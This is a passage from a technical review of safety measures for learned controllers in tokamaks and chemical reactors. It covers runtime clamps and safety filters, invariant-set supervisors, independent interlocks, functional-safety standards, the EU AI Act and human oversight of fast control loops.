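Even for the simple transport plant, the difference between average and worst-case error matters in practice. The theorem limits the largest error over every allowed b, but the published tests report averages over at most a few hundred functions. In a more general transport problem with a two-variable gain, Bhan and colleagues measured an average test error of 0.18 per cent, but in one example the error peaked at about 10 per cent of the gain. The plant still settled, though more slowly than with the exact gain.

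The tests also cover only a small part of the cases the theorems allow. All the functions in the first study came from one formula with a single adjustable number, whereas the theorem allows any shape within its limits. Lamarque and colleagues trained on trajectories from only ten plants, with γ between 2.7 and 3.2, and tested at 2.9. Their proof requires the network to reproduce how fast the gain changes over time. They skipped this in the simulation because the controller worked well without it, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the network they tested.

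Even a perfect gain protects only a plant that matches the model. Direct calculation for b = 2 shows how much room there is:

| Departure from the model | Effect with the exact gain for b = 2 |
|---|---|
| Material flows more slowly than assumed | Unstable if the speed is more than about 14% too low |
| Commands take effect late | Unstable if the delay exceeds 0.27 of the transit time |
| Every sensor reads 0.01 too high | The outlet settles 0.064 away from its target |
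| The actuator cannot exceed ±1 | A uniform disturbance above 0.26 is unrecoverable |

The last limit applies to any controller, learned or not. For a uniform disturbance, the backstepping command starts at 6.4 times the size of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.16 saturates the actuator. Above that size, the theorem's guarantee for "any starting condition" no longer holds.

Other proofs address some of these gaps. *Neural Operator Feedback for a First-Order PIDE with Spatially-Varying State Delay* (2024) handles delays inside the plant and reports an 11-fold speed-up, but guarantees only that the plant ends up near its target. *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (2025) covers a delay that the controller has to estimate. *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) allows a different delay for each actuator and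 leaves noise and incomplete measurements to future work. Each theorem adds one complication to an otherwise ideal plant, but a real reactor has several at once.

The form of the equation is a deeper restriction. A linear equation describes an exothermic reactor only near one operating point. Vazquez and colleagues warn that a design based on such an equation is valid at best for small disturbances, and that in some cases the linear model is stable while the nonlinear plant is not, even locally. Extensions to two or three dimensions mostly rely on simple shapes such as discs and balls. Even in one dimension, the usual transformation, which at each x uses only the values of u between 0 and x, is not enough for some plants. *Rapid Fredholm stabilization of the Kuramoto--Sivashinsky equation with unrestricted, spatially-varying anti-diffusion* (2026) uses a more general transformation and describes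 its continuity result as a step towards learning such gains.

A stable system can also exceed its limits before it settles. For b = 2, the theorem's formula allows a disturbance's norm to grow about 130-fold before it shrinks. The uniform disturbance described earlier peaks at 3.8 times its starting norm, but even that could be too much for a reactor with a temperature limit. Engineers need other tools, such as barrier functions, to keep the state within bounds throughout.

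### Tests outside simulation

No one appears to have published a test of a learned backstepping gain on physical apparatus. The nearest work is on road traffic, where stop-and-go waves obey PDEs similar to the transport example. *Mitigating Stop-and-Go Traffic Congestion with Operator Learning* (2024) describes learned controllers that performed well in simulations, including some with a traffic model calibrated on recorded motorway data. Recorded data cannot show how drivers would react to the controller, just as replays of past plasma shots cannot show how the plasma would react. For conventional backstepping, by contrast, *Bilateral backstepping control of coupled linear parabolic PDEs with spatially varying coefficients* (2021) cites experiments in which the method helped to control formations of robots.

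A heated rod would be a cheap first test for a learned gain. Heat diffuses through it much as in the reaction–diffusion equation, and small heaters along its length could imitate the reaction by adding heat in proportion to the local temperature. Engineers could change λ in software, compare the learned gain with a solved one on the same rod, and cut the power if the temperature rose too far. The experiment would include the sensor noise, delays and actuator limits that most of the theorems leave out.

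## Checks and limits on a learned controller while it runs

Most learned controllers run without a stability proof, so engineers put software between the network and the actuators to check measurements and commands in every cycle. Simple checks already run on tokamaks, but more elaborate ones that predict whether a command will take the plant past a limit have mostly run in simulation.

### PACMAN on DIII-D

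Several of the DIII-D controllers described earlier, including the profile MPC and the tearing-mode controller, run inside one framework called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes PACMAN as four blocks, with data moving only forward from one to the next.

The input block collects the latest measurements and runs three checks on them. It reads the equilibrium code's error signal, looks for impossible values such as a temperature below zero, and compares timestamps to catch old data. These checks can find missing or impossible data, but not data that are plausible but wrong. On RTCAKENN's first shot, a software bug turned the laser profiles into flat lines, which could have passed all three checks because a flat profile can be both positive and recent.

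The model block runs the networks. A model normally does not run if an essential measurement is missing. Models cannot pass results to one another, so if one depends on another's output, engineers have to combine the two. This separation prevents one model from delaying another and would let the software run them in parallel later. Engineers can replace the output of the edge-burst predictor with a preset signal to test how the rest of the system responds to an alarm without waiting for a burst.

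The controller block turns the models' outputs into commands. If any input or model that a controller relies on has reported an error, that controller issues no command in that cycle.

If the output block finds that two controllers have sent conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Its developers call this approach naive and suggest that one controller could later set a base level of beam power while another adds a small correction.

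Finally, the output block clamps every command:

u_sent = min(u_max, max(u_min, u))

The clamps limit beam and microwave power, gas-valve voltages, mirror angles and the currents in the coils that shape the three-dimensional field. People choose the limits (*PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, Nuclear News, 2026). Lower-level programs already enforce many of the same limits, and some can also refuse a request, such as one for too much total beam power.

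This arrangement makes it easier to change models. Andy Rothstein, who co-developed PACMAN, says in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) that building it and installing the first model took months, while installing the second took a couple of days. The limits stay in place when a model changes, but faster replacement could leave less time to test each new model.

A clamp guarantees only that each command is within its range, so PACMAN's developers claim too much when they write that the clamps guarantee that no bad command will reach the machine. In the earlier example of a reactor with x_{t+1} = 1.2 x_t + u_t and inputs between −1 and 1, a command of zero passes the clamp even when only strong cooling can save the reactor.

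### When no command is the wrong command

The developers also warn that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. The same reactor shows why. Suppose the temperature is 4 units above target when a sensor fails, and the controller sends nothing for two cycles:

| Response to the missing input | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| No cooling (u = 0) | 4.80 | 5.76 |
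| Half cooling (u = −0.5) | 4.30 | 4.66 |
| Full cooling (u = −1) | 3.80 | 3.56 |

Full cooling cannot lower the temperature once it is above 5. Half cooling is a poor command because the temperature keeps rising, but the plant is still recoverable after two cycles of it, whereas it is not recoverable after two cycles with no cooling.

The effect of sending no command also depends on what the actuator does without one. A heating system, for example, might keep its last power level or switch off. The rule that blocks conflicting commands has a similar weakness. If one controller commands a cut in beam power to 5 megawatts and another commands a cut to 4, the rule would block both, even though both commands would reduce power.

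PACMAN's developers propose adding default actions, such as a preset ramp-down meant to shut the plasma down safely. In many cases this would be better than sending no commands, but the plasma can become unstable during a ramp-down, which also needs working sensors and actuators. The preset sequence would therefore need tests that start from the kinds of plasma in which faults are likely.

### Safety filters

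Unlike a clamp, a safety filter takes the state of the plant into account, and changes the policy's command only as much as necessary to keep the plant within its limits. In training, the TCV team ended a simulated attempt when the plasma reached a limit. This teaches a policy to avoid the limit, but it cannot block a bad command on the machine, as a filter can.

The engineer first chooses a barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In each cycle, the filter then finds the input u that minimises

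‖u − u_p‖²

subject to

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x), u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

where u_p is the policy's command and α is a positive constant. The first constraint lets the plant approach the edge, but ever more slowly. If the plant starts inside the safe region and the constraint always holds, h never falls below zero.

For a reactor with a limit of 400 kelvin, let h = 400 − T and α = 0.1 per second. The constraint becomes

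dT/dt ≤ 0.1 (400 − T)

At 390 kelvin the reactor may heat by at most 1 kelvin per second, and at 399 kelvin by at most 0.1.

Suppose the temperature obeys dT/dt = 3 − 4u, where u is the opening of the coolant valve, from 0 to 1. At 390 kelvin, the policy outputs an opening of 0.4, which would heat the reactor by 1.4 kelvin per second. The filter raises the opening to 0.5, the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. If the policy had output 0.6, the filter would not have changed it.

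With limits on the inputs only, the filter reduces to a clamp, as *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) points out for the usual case of separate upper and lower limits. Limits on the state are harder to enforce. If the reaction in the example released enough heat to warm the tank by 5 kelvin per second, the tank would still warm by 1 kelvin per second with the valve fully open, and at 399 kelvin no permitted command would satisfy the constraint. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding a barrier function whose constraint can always be satisfied by a permitted command, rather than using the function.

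#### Why cooling lag matters

The example assumes that the valve changes the heating rate at once. In a real reactor, the valve first changes the temperature of the cooling jacket, which then cools the contents. The formula for dT/dt contains the jacket temperature but not the valve opening, so the filter cannot use the constraint to choose a valve opening. Control engineers call this a relative-degree problem. *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) uses physics-informed neural networks to construct barrier functions for such systems.

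A reactor with slow cooling has something like a braking distance. Suppose it is at 390 kelvin and heating by 1 kelvin per second, which the simple rule allows. If full cooling can reduce the heating rate by only 0.02 kelvin per second each second, the temperature will keep rising for 50 seconds and peak at 415 kelvin. A safer rule is

v² / (2r) ≤ 400 − T

where v is the heating rate and r is how fast cooling can reduce it. At 390 kelvin, this allows only 0.63 kelvin per second. Even this is optimistic for an exothermic reaction, which speeds up as the temperature rises and so reduces r.

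In a plant governed by a PDE, an input at the boundary also takes time to affect the rest of the plant. Hu and Liu (2024), in *Safe PDE Boundary Control with Neural Operators*, built a barrier filter around a neural operator and tested it in simulation. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) describes a related filter that solves a quadratic program in every control cycle. That filter is applied to handling soft objects, so the paper does not show how well the method would work on a reactor.

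### Invariant sets and a safety supervisor

Engineers can also calculate in advance which states are recoverable. A control invariant set is a set of states from which some permitted input always keeps the plant inside the set. The largest such set within the plant's limits contains every state that a perfect controller could keep safe.

In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) calculated the control invariant set for a simulated 100-litre tank with an exothermic reaction. The tank temperature had to stay between 345 and 355 kelvin, and the controller could set the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 kelvin. The set covered the full range of allowed tank temperatures but only part of the range of reactant concentrations.

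The heat balance explains why. At 350 kelvin, the coldest coolant can balance the heat of reaction only if the concentration is below about 0.65 moles per litre. If the tank starts at 350 kelvin and 0.8 moles per litre, the temperature passes 355 kelvin in less than 10 seconds despite full cooling, although a thermometer would at first show the tank in the middle of its permitted range. Below about 0.35 moles per litre, even the warmest coolant cannot stop the tank from cooling.

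A program called the Safety Supervisor checks each command from the policy by predicting the next state. If the predicted state is inside the set, the command goes to the plant. Otherwise, the software trains the policy further at the current state and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it takes a safe command from a backup table.

Training with the invariant set made the policies safer even without the supervisor. Twenty policies trained this way left the set in an average of 8.4 per cent of test episodes, compared with 34.3 per cent for policies trained without the set. The policy chosen for the supervisor test failed in 7.91 per cent of episodes on its own. With the supervisor, it had no failures in 10,000 episodes of 200 steps.

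The first test assumed a perfect model. Bo and colleagues then added random disturbances and calculated a smaller, robust set that allows for them. When the supervisor's predictions left out the disturbances, the plant left the set in 28 of 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor searched for the worst disturbance before approving each command, the plant again stayed in the set in every episode. The search took 0.2 seconds on average and each round of retraining took about 2 seconds, so two rounds fitted into the 6-second control interval.

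Protection may have reduced the plant's profitability. The most profitable steady state was at almost 355 kelvin, close to the edge of the set, but the trained policies settled far from that state. Bo and colleagues suggest that the way the reward balanced safety and profit led to safer but less profitable policies. They do not compare profits with and without the supervisor, so the supervisor's own effect on profit is unknown.

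The method is difficult to extend to a tubular reactor. The tank has only two state variables, while a discretised PDE may have thousands. A method that divides each variable's range into 100 parts needs 10,000 cells for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten.

### Correcting actions with a convex cost model

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, avoid calculating a safe set. They train a network to predict a cost c(s, a) for action a in state s, and use its slope to adjust each of the policy's actions:

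a_new = a − η ∂c/∂a

where η sets the size of the step. The network's structure makes the cost convex in a, so for any given state the cost surface is bowl-shaped and following the slope cannot lead to a false minimum.

The team tested this on a simulated polymerisation reactor that can run away at about 365 kelvin. Every half hour, the policy adjusted the feed of initiator, which starts the reaction, and the coolant temperature. The training data came from conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings. In the results, 0 is the score of the worst run in those data and 100 the score of the best:

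| Policy | Startup | Change from 350 to 355 K | Change from 355 to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of past actions | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Offline RL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Offline RL with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but also made the polymer concentration overshoot. It had little effect on the strong policy's average scores, but the worst startup run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

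An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but corrections based on the convex network reduced the cost more steadily. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions. A network can predict cost well from the state alone, but correcting an action requires a model that gets the action's effect right.

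These results are evidence of performance more than safety. The cost function measures distance from the target temperature and polymer concentration, not from the runaway limit, and no constraint stops a correction from pushing the reactor past that limit. Durkin and colleagues report that the corrected imitation policy stayed within safe bounds in the change from 355 to 350 kelvin, where it improved most. But the reactor cools in that task, so the risk of runaway is lower than in the other two.

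### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. Engineers set aside some runs for calibration and measure the model's prediction error on each. With 99 calibration runs, the error on a new run should be no larger than the 90th smallest error, Q, at least 90 per cent of the time. If Q is 6 kelvin and the temperature limit is 400 kelvin, the controller accepts only plans with a predicted peak of 394 kelvin or less.

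A safety margin calculated from calibration runs works if new runs resemble them. Model exploitation breaks that assumption because the planner tends to choose plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. In *From Uncertain to Safe*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025) therefore give more weight to calibration runs that score well on safety and performance, since the chosen plans should also score well. Their method, SafeDiffCon, uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a complete plan of states and inputs. They include the margin both when training the network and when generating plans with it.

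All three tests were in simulation. The first controlled the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and the second steered smoke around a forbidden region. In the third, the controller had to follow targets for a tokamak's pressure and current distribution while keeping the edge safety factor above 4.98. The effect of the margin was:

| Task | Unsafe runs without margin | Unsafe runs with margin | Performance without margin | Performance with margin |
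|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation | 30% | 0% | Error 0.0006 | Error 0.0011 |
| Smoke | 12% | 0% | 64% reached target | 35% reached target |
| Tokamak | 28% | 0% | Error 0.0269 | Error 0.0094 |

The margin nearly doubled the error in the Burgers task and almost halved the smoke that reached the target in the smoke task. It improved performance in the tokamak task, so safety does not always worsen performance. SafeDiffCon was the only method tested that avoided violations in all three tasks. Several others, including a version of MPC, avoided them in the Burgers and tokamak tasks but had larger errors.

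The Burgers test had only 50 runs, and a method that fails 6 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them. The theorem also guarantees coverage only on average, so failures could be concentrated in the hardest conditions.

SafeDiffCon took about 2.4 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce its answer for the Burgers task. That is far too slow for feedback in a tokamak, but it could be fast enough for planning a shot or controlling a chemical reactor that needs a new command every half hour.

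### Limits tested on tokamaks

The closest equivalent to a safety filter on a real tokamak is proximity control on DIII-D. *Proximity Control and Robust VDE Protection on DIII-D and KSTAR* describes a controller that changes other controllers' targets and actuator limits when the plasma gets too close to instability. For vertical stability, the controller uses the instability's growth rate to measure how close the plasma is, and one version estimates that rate with a neural network.

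When the growth rate rises past a threshold, the controller makes the plasma less elongated and adjusts its distance from the inner wall. *Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D* reports that this reliably prevented vertical displacement events at average growth rates of up to 800 per second. In one demonstration, the controller held the growth rate at that value for more than 3 seconds. *Vertical instability studies and novel real-time metrics applications for proximity controller development* reports that a growth-rate controller has also been implemented on TCV.

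Proximity control acts early because a slow controller cannot correct the plasma's movement once it begins. At a growth rate of 800 per second, an uncorrected displacement would grow by a factor of about nine million in one 20-millisecond PACMAN cycle. PACMAN's developers say it is unsuitable for such events. A separate fast loop has to control the plasma's height, while proximity control keeps the growth rate low enough for that loop to handle.

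These results come from machine experiments, but they concern limits on shape targets in a largely conventional control system, so they do not show that a filter can correct bad commands that a learned policy sends directly to the coils. PACMAN's clamps have operated alongside learned policies on DIII-D, but the published results do not include how often a clamp changed a command or whether it prevented harm.

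### Falling back on a conventional controller

If a policy behaves badly, the software can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers trust. This works only if the simpler controller can still bring the plant back from its current state.

Suppose the fallback controller for the example reactor uses at most 60 per cent of the cooling. It can then recover the plant only from below 3, not 5, so a supervisor that switches to the fallback at 4 does so too late, even though a better controller could still recover the plant.

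Detecting the fault also takes time. If the supervisor needs two cycles and the policy applies no cooling meanwhile, the temperature deviation grows by 44 per cent. The fallback then succeeds only if the deviation is below 2.1 when the fault begins. If the faulty policy instead heats the reactor at full power during those two cycles, the deviation must start below 0.56. The handover threshold should therefore depend on the worst command the policy could send before the switch, which is one reason to limit how quickly commands can change.

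The fallback also needs to start from a suitable internal state. If a PID controller has been adding up errors while the policy was in charge, its integral term may be large enough at takeover for its first command to disturb the plant. The disruptions after handovers on HL-3 illustrate why the fallback itself has to be reliable.

For some faults, the right fallback is to shut down. *Development and Experimental Qualification of Novel Disruption Prevention Techniques on DIII-D* (Barr, 2021) reports that an emergency shutdown is significantly more likely to succeed if the plasma first changes to a limited shape, in which its edge rests against a solid surface. An automatic ramp-down in PACMAN would have to include steps like this and start while the coils can still change the shape.

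### What every filter depends on

A filter relies on its model of the plant, its estimate of the state and the actuators' remaining strength, and any of these can fail. The valve example shows the effect of each failure.

Suppose deposits on the wall reduce the cooling from 4u to 3u, but the filter still uses the old value. At 390 kelvin it opens the valve to 0.5 and predicts that the reactor will heat by 1 kelvin per second, but the actual rate is 1.5. As the temperature rises, the filter opens the valve further, but always by too little. Even if the reaction's heat stayed constant, the temperature would settle at 410 kelvin, 10 kelvin above the limit.

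Tests cannot reveal this problem if the filter and the simulated plant use the same equations. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) uses a more demanding test, a simulated stirred tank whose parameters differ from those in the controller's estimated model. Engineers can allow for such errors by designing for the weakest plausible cooling. In the example, the filter would then open the valve to 0.67 at 390 kelvin. But it would also intervene when the cooling is working normally.

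An error in the state estimate shifts the limit that the filter enforces in practice. If the thermometer reads 2 kelvin too low, even a filter with a perfect model will let the true temperature approach 402 kelvin instead of 400. Underestimating the concentration, as in the earlier thermometer example, can be worse.

Actuators can also lose strength during operation. If a pump fault halves the original cooling, a fully open valve removes only 2 kelvin per second while the reaction adds 3, so the filter cannot stop the temperature from rising. The filter therefore needs up-to-date actuator limits, and it has to keep the plant far enough from danger to survive a plausible failure. Redirecting the remaining gyrotrons after one fails, as ECHO does on DIII-D, helps but cannot replace the lost power.

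The policy and the filter often use the same sensors and sometimes the same model. A fault in a shared sensor or model can cause the policy to issue a dangerous command and the filter to let it through. A separate sensor might help, but running the filter more often would not.

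## Independent protection systems, safety standards and human responsibility

One faulty sensor can cause both a policy and its safety filter to make errors, so hazardous plants also have a protection system that shares as little as possible with the controller.

### Layers of protection

In an exothermic reactor, the control system keeps the temperature near its target. If the temperature rises too far, an alarm alerts an operator. If it keeps rising, an independent shutdown system with its own thermometer, logic and valves stops the feed and opens the cooling fully. If pressure still builds up, it forces open a relief valve that uses no software.

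Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, the shutdown system fails one time in 1,000, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel bursts at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year

or once in ten million years. Now suppose that the controller, alarm and shutdown system share one thermometer, and that a stuck reading causes one in 50 of the control failures. In those cases only the relief valve is left. The rate rises to about 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 50,000 years, which is 200 times worse.

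Engineers normally keep learned controllers out of the shutdown system. That system's task is often simple, such as stopping the feed at 400 kelvin, and a few tests above and below that temperature can check it. A neural network would add new ways to fail without doing the job any better. If it needed many measurements, it would also have to share instruments with the control system, which separating the two systems is meant to prevent.

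A learned model can still add protection if it can request a shutdown but not block one. A network that detects a runaway early could stop the feed before the temperature reaches the limit, and if it missed the runaway, the fixed rule would still act. The network would also raise some false alarms, each of which would stop production unnecessarily.

A policy outside the shutdown system still affects safety, because it influences how often the system has to act. Roughly,

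accident rate = demands per year × chance that the shutdown system fails

If the protection system fails on one demand in 1,000, and a new control policy raises demands from one every ten years to one a year, accidents that the system fails to prevent become ten times as frequent.

This can happen even when the policy controls the plant better. Suppose a reactor's target is 390 kelvin, its limit is 400, and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 kelvin. A policy halves the standard deviation, so the engineers raise the target to 396. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance of being over the limit at any moment becomes about 100 times higher. The higher target also leaves less time to respond to a fault. If the cooling fails and the reactor heats by 0.5 kelvin per second, it reaches the limit in 8 seconds instead of 20.

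### Control and protection on ITER

ITER has three layers of control, as Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection*. The plasma control system runs the machine in normal conditions. The interlock system protects the machine from damage, and a central safety system protects people and handles nuclear hazards. ITER's *Control systems* lists the superconducting magnets and the heating, fuelling and cooling equipment among the main sources of risk to the machine.

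The interlocks use plain wiring, industrial controllers or configurable chips called FPGAs, depending on how fast they must respond. The FPGA units run in redundant pairs, and their developers follow the guidelines of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems.

Stopping ITER abruptly puts large mechanical and thermal loads on its structure and can keep the machine out of use. In an immediate termination, the interlocks discharge the main coils through resistors as fast as possible and trigger disruption mitigation, and the plasma controller loses control. Some faults do not require such a fast response, so Karkinsky and colleagues designed a system that gives the plasma controller a limited time to lower the stored energy first.

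The system recognises 42 stop codes. For each code, a table sets how much time can pass before each of up to 32 protective actions. A later fault can shorten a deadline but never extend it. For example, one fault might set a deadline of 60 seconds for discharging the coils. If another fault 20 seconds later sets a deadline of 10 seconds, the counter drops from 40 to 10. If the second deadline is 90 seconds, the counter continues from 40. When the counter reaches zero, the interlock acts, whatever the plasma controller is doing.

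A learned policy would belong in the plasma control layer, and this design would suit it because the protection does not depend on the policy working. A faulty policy could still waste the time allowed, and the machine would then stop abruptly, which the delay was meant to prevent. Karkinsky and colleagues have tested a prototype on a platform that closely imitates real operation. They plan to write procedures for filling in the table of deadlines, which will draw on hazard analyses.

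### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 covers safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, the four levels limit failures to fewer than one in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demands, respectively.

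Hardware fails partly at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate and install backups. Software failures come from design mistakes, and a second copy of the same program will contain the same mistakes. The standards therefore regulate software development. Engineers write down each safety requirement, trace it through the design to a test, and repeat the relevant checks after every change.

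ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, examines how far machine learning can meet such requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. One difficulty is that a trained network has training data in place of a detailed specification, so an engineer cannot point to the part of the network that meets a particular requirement. Adding examples to fix one hazard may also change how the network handles another.

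Ordinary software tests also reveal less about a neural network than about conventional software. Testers often check that their tests have run every line of a program and followed every branch. In conventional software, a rule for an unusual situation has its own lines, so testers can spot an untested rule by finding lines that never ran. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it behaves on other inputs.

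Statistical testing is an alternative, but engineers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and often unlike one another.

TR 5469 sorts learned components by their role:

| Level | Role of the learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
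| A | Part of the safety system | A network that triggers a shutdown |
| B | Used only while developing the safety system | A tool that helps engineers design a shutdown rule |
| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that changes how often the interlock acts |
| D | Outside, and separated so that it has no effect | A model whose output never reaches the reactor |

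A separate scale classifies technology by how well it fits the standards. Class I can follow the existing standards, Class II needs extra methods to fill the gaps, and Class III has no known adequate methods. Deep networks are more likely to be in Class II or III. A policy controlling a hazardous reactor would normally be at level C, so it would need its own safety evidence even with an independent interlock behind it. TR 5469 limits levels A to C to components that finish learning before they go into service, so a policy that keeps learning on the plant would fit only level D.

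TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. Part 1 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), will contain requirements. It joined the work programme in May 2024. The proposed Part 2 covers guidance. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

### The EU AI Act

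The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include an industrial controller if it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the definition of a safety component, and according to the National Law Review it entered into force on 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for non-safety tasks, such as performance optimisation, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

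A policy that saves steam counts as performance optimisation, but on an exothermic reactor its failure might also endanger people. The new paragraphs do not specify whether to assess that danger on the assumption that the plant's interlock works. A company could argue that a failed policy endangers nobody if an independent system would shut the reactor down. A regulator could reply that interlocks sometimes fail, and that the policy affects how often the plant needs them.

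An AI system used as a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that needs third-party assessment under listed EU laws, or to a listed use such as critical infrastructure. The main duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for components of products. The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. EUROGIP explains that equivalent requirements will be added to the machinery rules through a separate legal act, due by 2 August 2028.

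The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. That rule does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a policy with new weights but the same structure would lose the exemption. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which probably covers the policies used on today's tokamaks.

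### Guidance for plant operators

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, advises owners to check whether an established method would do the job before choosing AI. It also advises them to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

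The guidance is strictest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For learned controllers in general, the agencies recommend testing away from the plant, then with real control hardware, and only then in production. The staged introduction at Yokkaichi followed a similar order.

The advice to keep a person in the loop is practical on a distillation column, where operators once adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, but a tokamak's controller issues commands too quickly for anyone to approve each one.

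### Human control of a fast loop

Andy Rothstein, a co-developer of PACMAN, says in the article by gHale that even a very focused operator takes on the order of seconds to respond. In one second, PACMAN completes about 50 cycles and the policy on TCV issues 10,000 commands. An operator with a stop button can end a shot that is going wrong slowly, but cannot correct a vertical instability.

Before the shot, people therefore have to choose the targets, the limits on each actuator, and the conditions under which another controller takes over. On DIII-D, for example, operators set how high the predicted risk of a tearing mode must be before the microwaves move to prevent it. ITER's table of deadlines records a harder judgement about how long the machine can safely wait after each type of fault.

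After a shot, engineers can find out what the policy did if the software recorded every input, command and change of controller. If they also have the exact version of the network and the contents of any memory it uses, they can replay the inputs, and a policy without random choices will reproduce its commands. They can then change one sensor reading at a time to see which ones affected the commands, although this may not explain why training produced that response.

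CISA holds humans ultimately responsible for functional safety and advises companies to agree in advance on the duties of the plant owner, the AI supplier and the firm that connects the systems. When a control loop runs in milliseconds, it would make little sense to hold the operator on duty responsible for a single bad command, because the people who approved the policy, its limits and its tests had the real opportunity to prevent it.

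### Attention and skill in slow plants

In a chemical plant, an operator often has time to notice a problem and take over. But operators get little practice when a policy works well, and the rare problems they have to handle are likely to be difficult. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. CISA gives no measurements to support this, but the warning is plausible for a plant like Yokkaichi, where operators never needed to take over during the 35-day trial.

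Operators can also intervene when they should not. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, is puzzled by how cautiously the automated car is driving, and makes things more dangerous by taking over. At Yokkaichi, nervous operators phoned to ask about stopping the policy when it was apparently working properly. But an operator who learned from this to ignore strange valve movements might miss a real fault.

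Training can help with both problems. CISA suggests teaching staff how to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses, and what to do when the output is wrong. Plants could also schedule regular manual operation. If operators ran a column by hand for one day in 30, the plant would lose about 3 per cent of the policy's savings. Practice during normal operation would not prepare them for every emergency, so they would also need to train on a simulator that includes sensor faults and failed cooling.

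### False data and remote access

An attacker who can alter measurements may be able to make a policy choose the wrong actions without touching its software. Some networks also produce very different outputs after small, carefully chosen changes to their inputs. Range checks can miss such changes, as they can miss slight sensor drift. A shutdown system with its own sensors and a separate network limits the damage, but only if the attacker cannot also reach that system.

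CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to an AI system that has no standing access to the control network. That works for a model that predicts maintenance needs, but not for a policy that controls the plant, because the policy has to send commands back. It is probably safer to run the policy inside the control network and train it outside. Staff would then test and approve each new version before installing it.

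Retraining creates another risk, because someone who can change the plant's records can influence the next version of the policy. Engineers therefore have to protect the training data as well as the live measurements. They also need to keep an earlier version of the policy that they can restore, and the plant must be able to run with the AI system disconnected.

### What the incident record can show

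Tokamak teams have published several failures of their own policies, including the excessive coil current on EAST, the lost snowflake plasma on TCV and the oscillating beam power on DIII-D. A software fault may have caused the oscillation on DIII-D, and it can be hard to distinguish errors in the policy from faults in the software around it. These cases do not show how often learned controllers fail, because research teams deliberately try difficult plasmas and untested methods.

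Industrial experience is harder to interpret. The companies at Yokkaichi report no problems with their policy, but a lack of published accidents elsewhere would be weak evidence of safety without a count of how many plants use learned controllers and for how long. Investigators could also miss a policy's part in an accident. If a policy had moved a reactor closer to its limit before a pump failed, they might list only the pump failure as the cause.

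Serious accidents are too rare for operating records to show soon whether learned controllers are safe. If 100 plants ran them for ten years without a serious accident, the record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one accident per 330 years of plant operation. The interlocks would also be responsible for some of that safety record.

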